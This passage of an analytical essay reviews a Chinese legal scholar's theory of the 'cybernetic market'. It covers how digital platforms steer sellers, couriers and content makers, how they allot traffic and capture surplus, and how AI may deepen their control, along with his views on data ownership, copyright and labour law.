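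A recent article in English on the "cybernetic market" takes the argument furthest. It is almost certainly Hu's, judging by its content and funding. It continues the author's earlier research on digital architecture as a productive space, and uses Hu's ideas of "illegal emergence" and "phase transition". A project on "intelligent social governance" at the Peking University Wuhan Institute of Artificial Intelligence funded the work.

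Hu's other known links to AI institutes are slight. The website of Peking University's AI institute carries his university profile, but the profile lists only his law school post. Peking University Law School's *Review || Global Chair Lecture 76* names him among the faculty at a March 2024 lecture on AI and justice by Benjamin Liebman, who directs Columbia University's Center for Chinese Law.

### How a marketplace becomes an organiser

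The article starts from the old economic question of why firms exist if people can simply trade with one another. The usual answer is that trading has costs. A taxi company that had to find a driver, agree a price and check the driver's record for every trip would soon prefer to hire staff. Platforms reduce these costs so much that the work can move from the firm back into a market. Work that divides into small, separate tasks moves first, which is why one-to-one services did so well in the sharing economy.

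Hu argues that this eventually makes the market less free, because the information that makes trading cheap also lets the platform steer it. Early platforms mostly provided software for buyers and sellers to deal with each other. Competition from other platforms and concerns about security and order then led them to add ratings, compulsory disclosure, automatic matching and different prices for different people. Some shopping platforms now order goods directly from sellers on strict conditions. A contract still completes each sale, but many sales would not happen without the platform's payment system and the customers it sends.

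Hu calls the result a cybernetic market. Cybernetics is the study of systems that control themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does when it turns heating on or off according to the temperature. A platform uses data from each sale to change the conditions of later sales. It can do this while owning few of the goods and employing few of the workers.

He compares this with a planned economy, as some political economists have. The planner here is a company that works within its own software, which can cover many provinces at once, while a local government can coordinate business only within its own area.

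Hu also claims that platforms reduce the surplus of both buyers and sellers. Suppose a customer would pay up to 90 yuan for a kettle and the seller would accept as little as 50. At a price of 70, each has a surplus of 20 yuan. A platform that can estimate both limits can raise the customer's price, lower the seller's share, and keep the difference.

He says elsewhere in the article that platforms' infrastructure raises social welfare. The two claims are compatible if platforms create large gains and keep most of them, but checking this would require data on prices and sellers' margins over time, which the article doesn't give. Hu argues throughout from general reasoning and familiar examples, and doesn't measure how far any market has changed.

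### Sellers and video makers

How much control a platform has depends on what people make there. Hu distinguishes platforms for "material labour", which deal in goods and offline services, from platforms for "immaterial labour", which deal in content such as videos, live streams and online novels. He admits that large companies usually combine the two, often using one to subsidise the other.

The difference is clearest in how platforms allot attention, or "traffic". If a thousand sellers offer much the same kettle, the platform can use sales figures and customer ratings to rank them all by one standard and send buyers to those at the top. A seller near the bottom could draw a crowd in a street market by cutting the price, but on the platform even a free kettle will attract few people if nobody sees it. The platform can therefore press sellers on price, since it can easily replace any one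 of them.

A woman who makes cooking videos is harder for a platform to manage. Viewers want different things, so there is no common standard for judging whether her videos are better than someone else's. She can also serve a million more viewers without making another video. Over time, people come back for her in particular. The Chinese industry calls such a following "private" traffic, and calls the viewers a platform sends her "public" traffic. A large private following lets her bargain with the platform or even oppose it.

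Platforms respond by giving their stars more exposure while making it harder for them to leave. They also promote newcomers and try to shape viewers' tastes to depend less on any one performer. In Hu's view, both kinds of platform aim to keep as much of the traffic as possible under their control.

This partly answers Sharma's objection that Hu neglects what workers can do for themselves, but it mostly concerns stars. A courier has no followers, and the main way to put pressure on a delivery app is to work for another one. Hu says that workers do move between such platforms because the tasks are similar. Platforms therefore sometimes use what the article calls a "binary measure", apparently a translation of 二选一 ("choose one of two"), the practice of making people work or sell on only one platform.

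He says that the rich tend to get richer on content platforms, but also that competition stops anyone from holding a high position for long. These claims seem to conflict, but perhaps a few people get most of the attention at any moment and are soon replaced by others. Records of how long the top accounts stay at the top could test this, but the article has none.

### Who should own the data?

The article also bears on China's plans for a market in data. Hu separates the information that people display or exchange, such as a video or a product page, from the supporting information that keeps order, such as proof of identity and credit records. Supporting information is often more useful when everyone can rely on it than when its owner sells it. Hu suggests that officials should ask which data become more valuable through trade before they build markets for data.

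Identity is one of his examples. If a market in identity exists at all, he expects providers of identity services to compete and people to choose among them. This is hard to reconcile with the single, state-provided digital identity in his 2024 Chinese book. The state could perhaps set a common standard for several providers to follow, but Hu does not work out such an arrangement in the article.

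He also doubts that ownership of data should be fixed in advance. Nobody knows what a set of delivery records is worth until someone has used it, and an early owner could block the uses that would have made it valuable. He does not think that paying people a "data dividend" would address the main issue either, because couriers and sellers mainly get opportunity from data: the next order or the next customer. Hu therefore prefers rules that keep data moving.

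But a dividend has one advantage over an opportunity, because a courier can spend money anywhere but gets the next order only if the platform chooses to send it. Rules that keep data moving within a platform would not reduce this power, so Hu's proposal helps couriers only if the data can also move to other platforms, as he wanted in 2019. In the newer article he puts more weight on organisation. He warns that free movement alone may leave resources scattered, and thinks it desirable for a unified platform to deploy them.

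### What AI changes

Hu discusses AI mainly at the end of the article, as the next stage of this development. He expects markets to become more automated and to work more like organisations that run themselves.

The first change Hu expects is that machines will supply more and more of the content that platforms depend on. On early platforms, users supplied most of it. His examples include virtual idols, soundtracks, templates for web articles, and text and voice conversations. Driverless transport and unmanned logistics would extend the change to physical services.

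If this happens, the cooking-video maker loses some of her bargaining power, because the platform can fill her viewers' screens with other videos at almost no cost. Content platforms would start to resemble shopping platforms, with many replaceable suppliers. But Hu says earlier in the same article that creative work is hard to replace, and that even the avatar business still depends mostly on real people. He doesn't reconcile this with putting virtual idols first in his list of machine-made content. Much depends on whether viewers care who made a video, which can't be determined from his theory of production alone.

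AI also speeds up the feedback. It can analyse customers' behaviour, score workers, check faces, choose who sees an offer and change prices from moment to moment. A human dispatcher might look at a driver's record once a month, while software can update the driver's score after every trip. Two customers may see different prices for the same kettle without knowing it. Hu warns that automation may threaten the freedom of consumers and workers to choose and their right to be informed. He gives this warning only one sentence in the main text and proposes no specific remedy.

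The third effect is on the concentration of power. Large platforms already grow by subsidising one service with another, buying companies in new fields and using their existing customers to enter new markets. AI also needs data centres, chips and a great deal of electricity, and Hu expects these needs to strengthen the advantage of the largest platforms. He doesn't compare costs or market shares, so the article doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from AI and how much the platforms already had.

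These changes would put pressure on several areas of law. Hu says that as content becomes cheap, and cheaper still with AI, the rights in a single work matter less than control of the space where it circulates. For instance, users may be free to share and parody a song inside a video app but not to take it elsewhere. The song's maker may also care more about being seen than about being paid for copies. Hu writes that intellectual property rights "seem to be coming to an end". That is too strong even by his own evidence, which shows that large platforms came to defend copyright.

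Hu notes that Chinese courts often treat platforms as middlemen that take a commission, and their workers as independent traders. This description becomes harder to defend as platforms use software to decide more about which jobs workers get and on what terms. Hu attributes the courts' position partly to what it would cost platforms to employ everyone, but he doesn't say when he thinks a worker should count as an employee.

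He also thinks the "marketplace of ideas", the belief that good ideas win through open competition, describes online speech poorly. Ratings and reputation do little to improve what huge numbers of casual users post. He would pay more attention to matching different kinds of speech with the people who want them, as platforms already do with search and recommendation algorithms. But better matching gives more influence to whoever runs the algorithm, and a platform may profit from showing people something other than what serves them best.

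In these texts, Hu focuses on the companies that use AI. He does not discuss loss of control over AI or say what an AI statute should contain. He largely assumes that the platform will direct the technology, but that may not hold. If customers let another company's AI system do their shopping, it could compare kettles across several sites and ignore each site's ranking. The platform would still handle payment and delivery, but it would lose some of its power to decide which sellers customers see.
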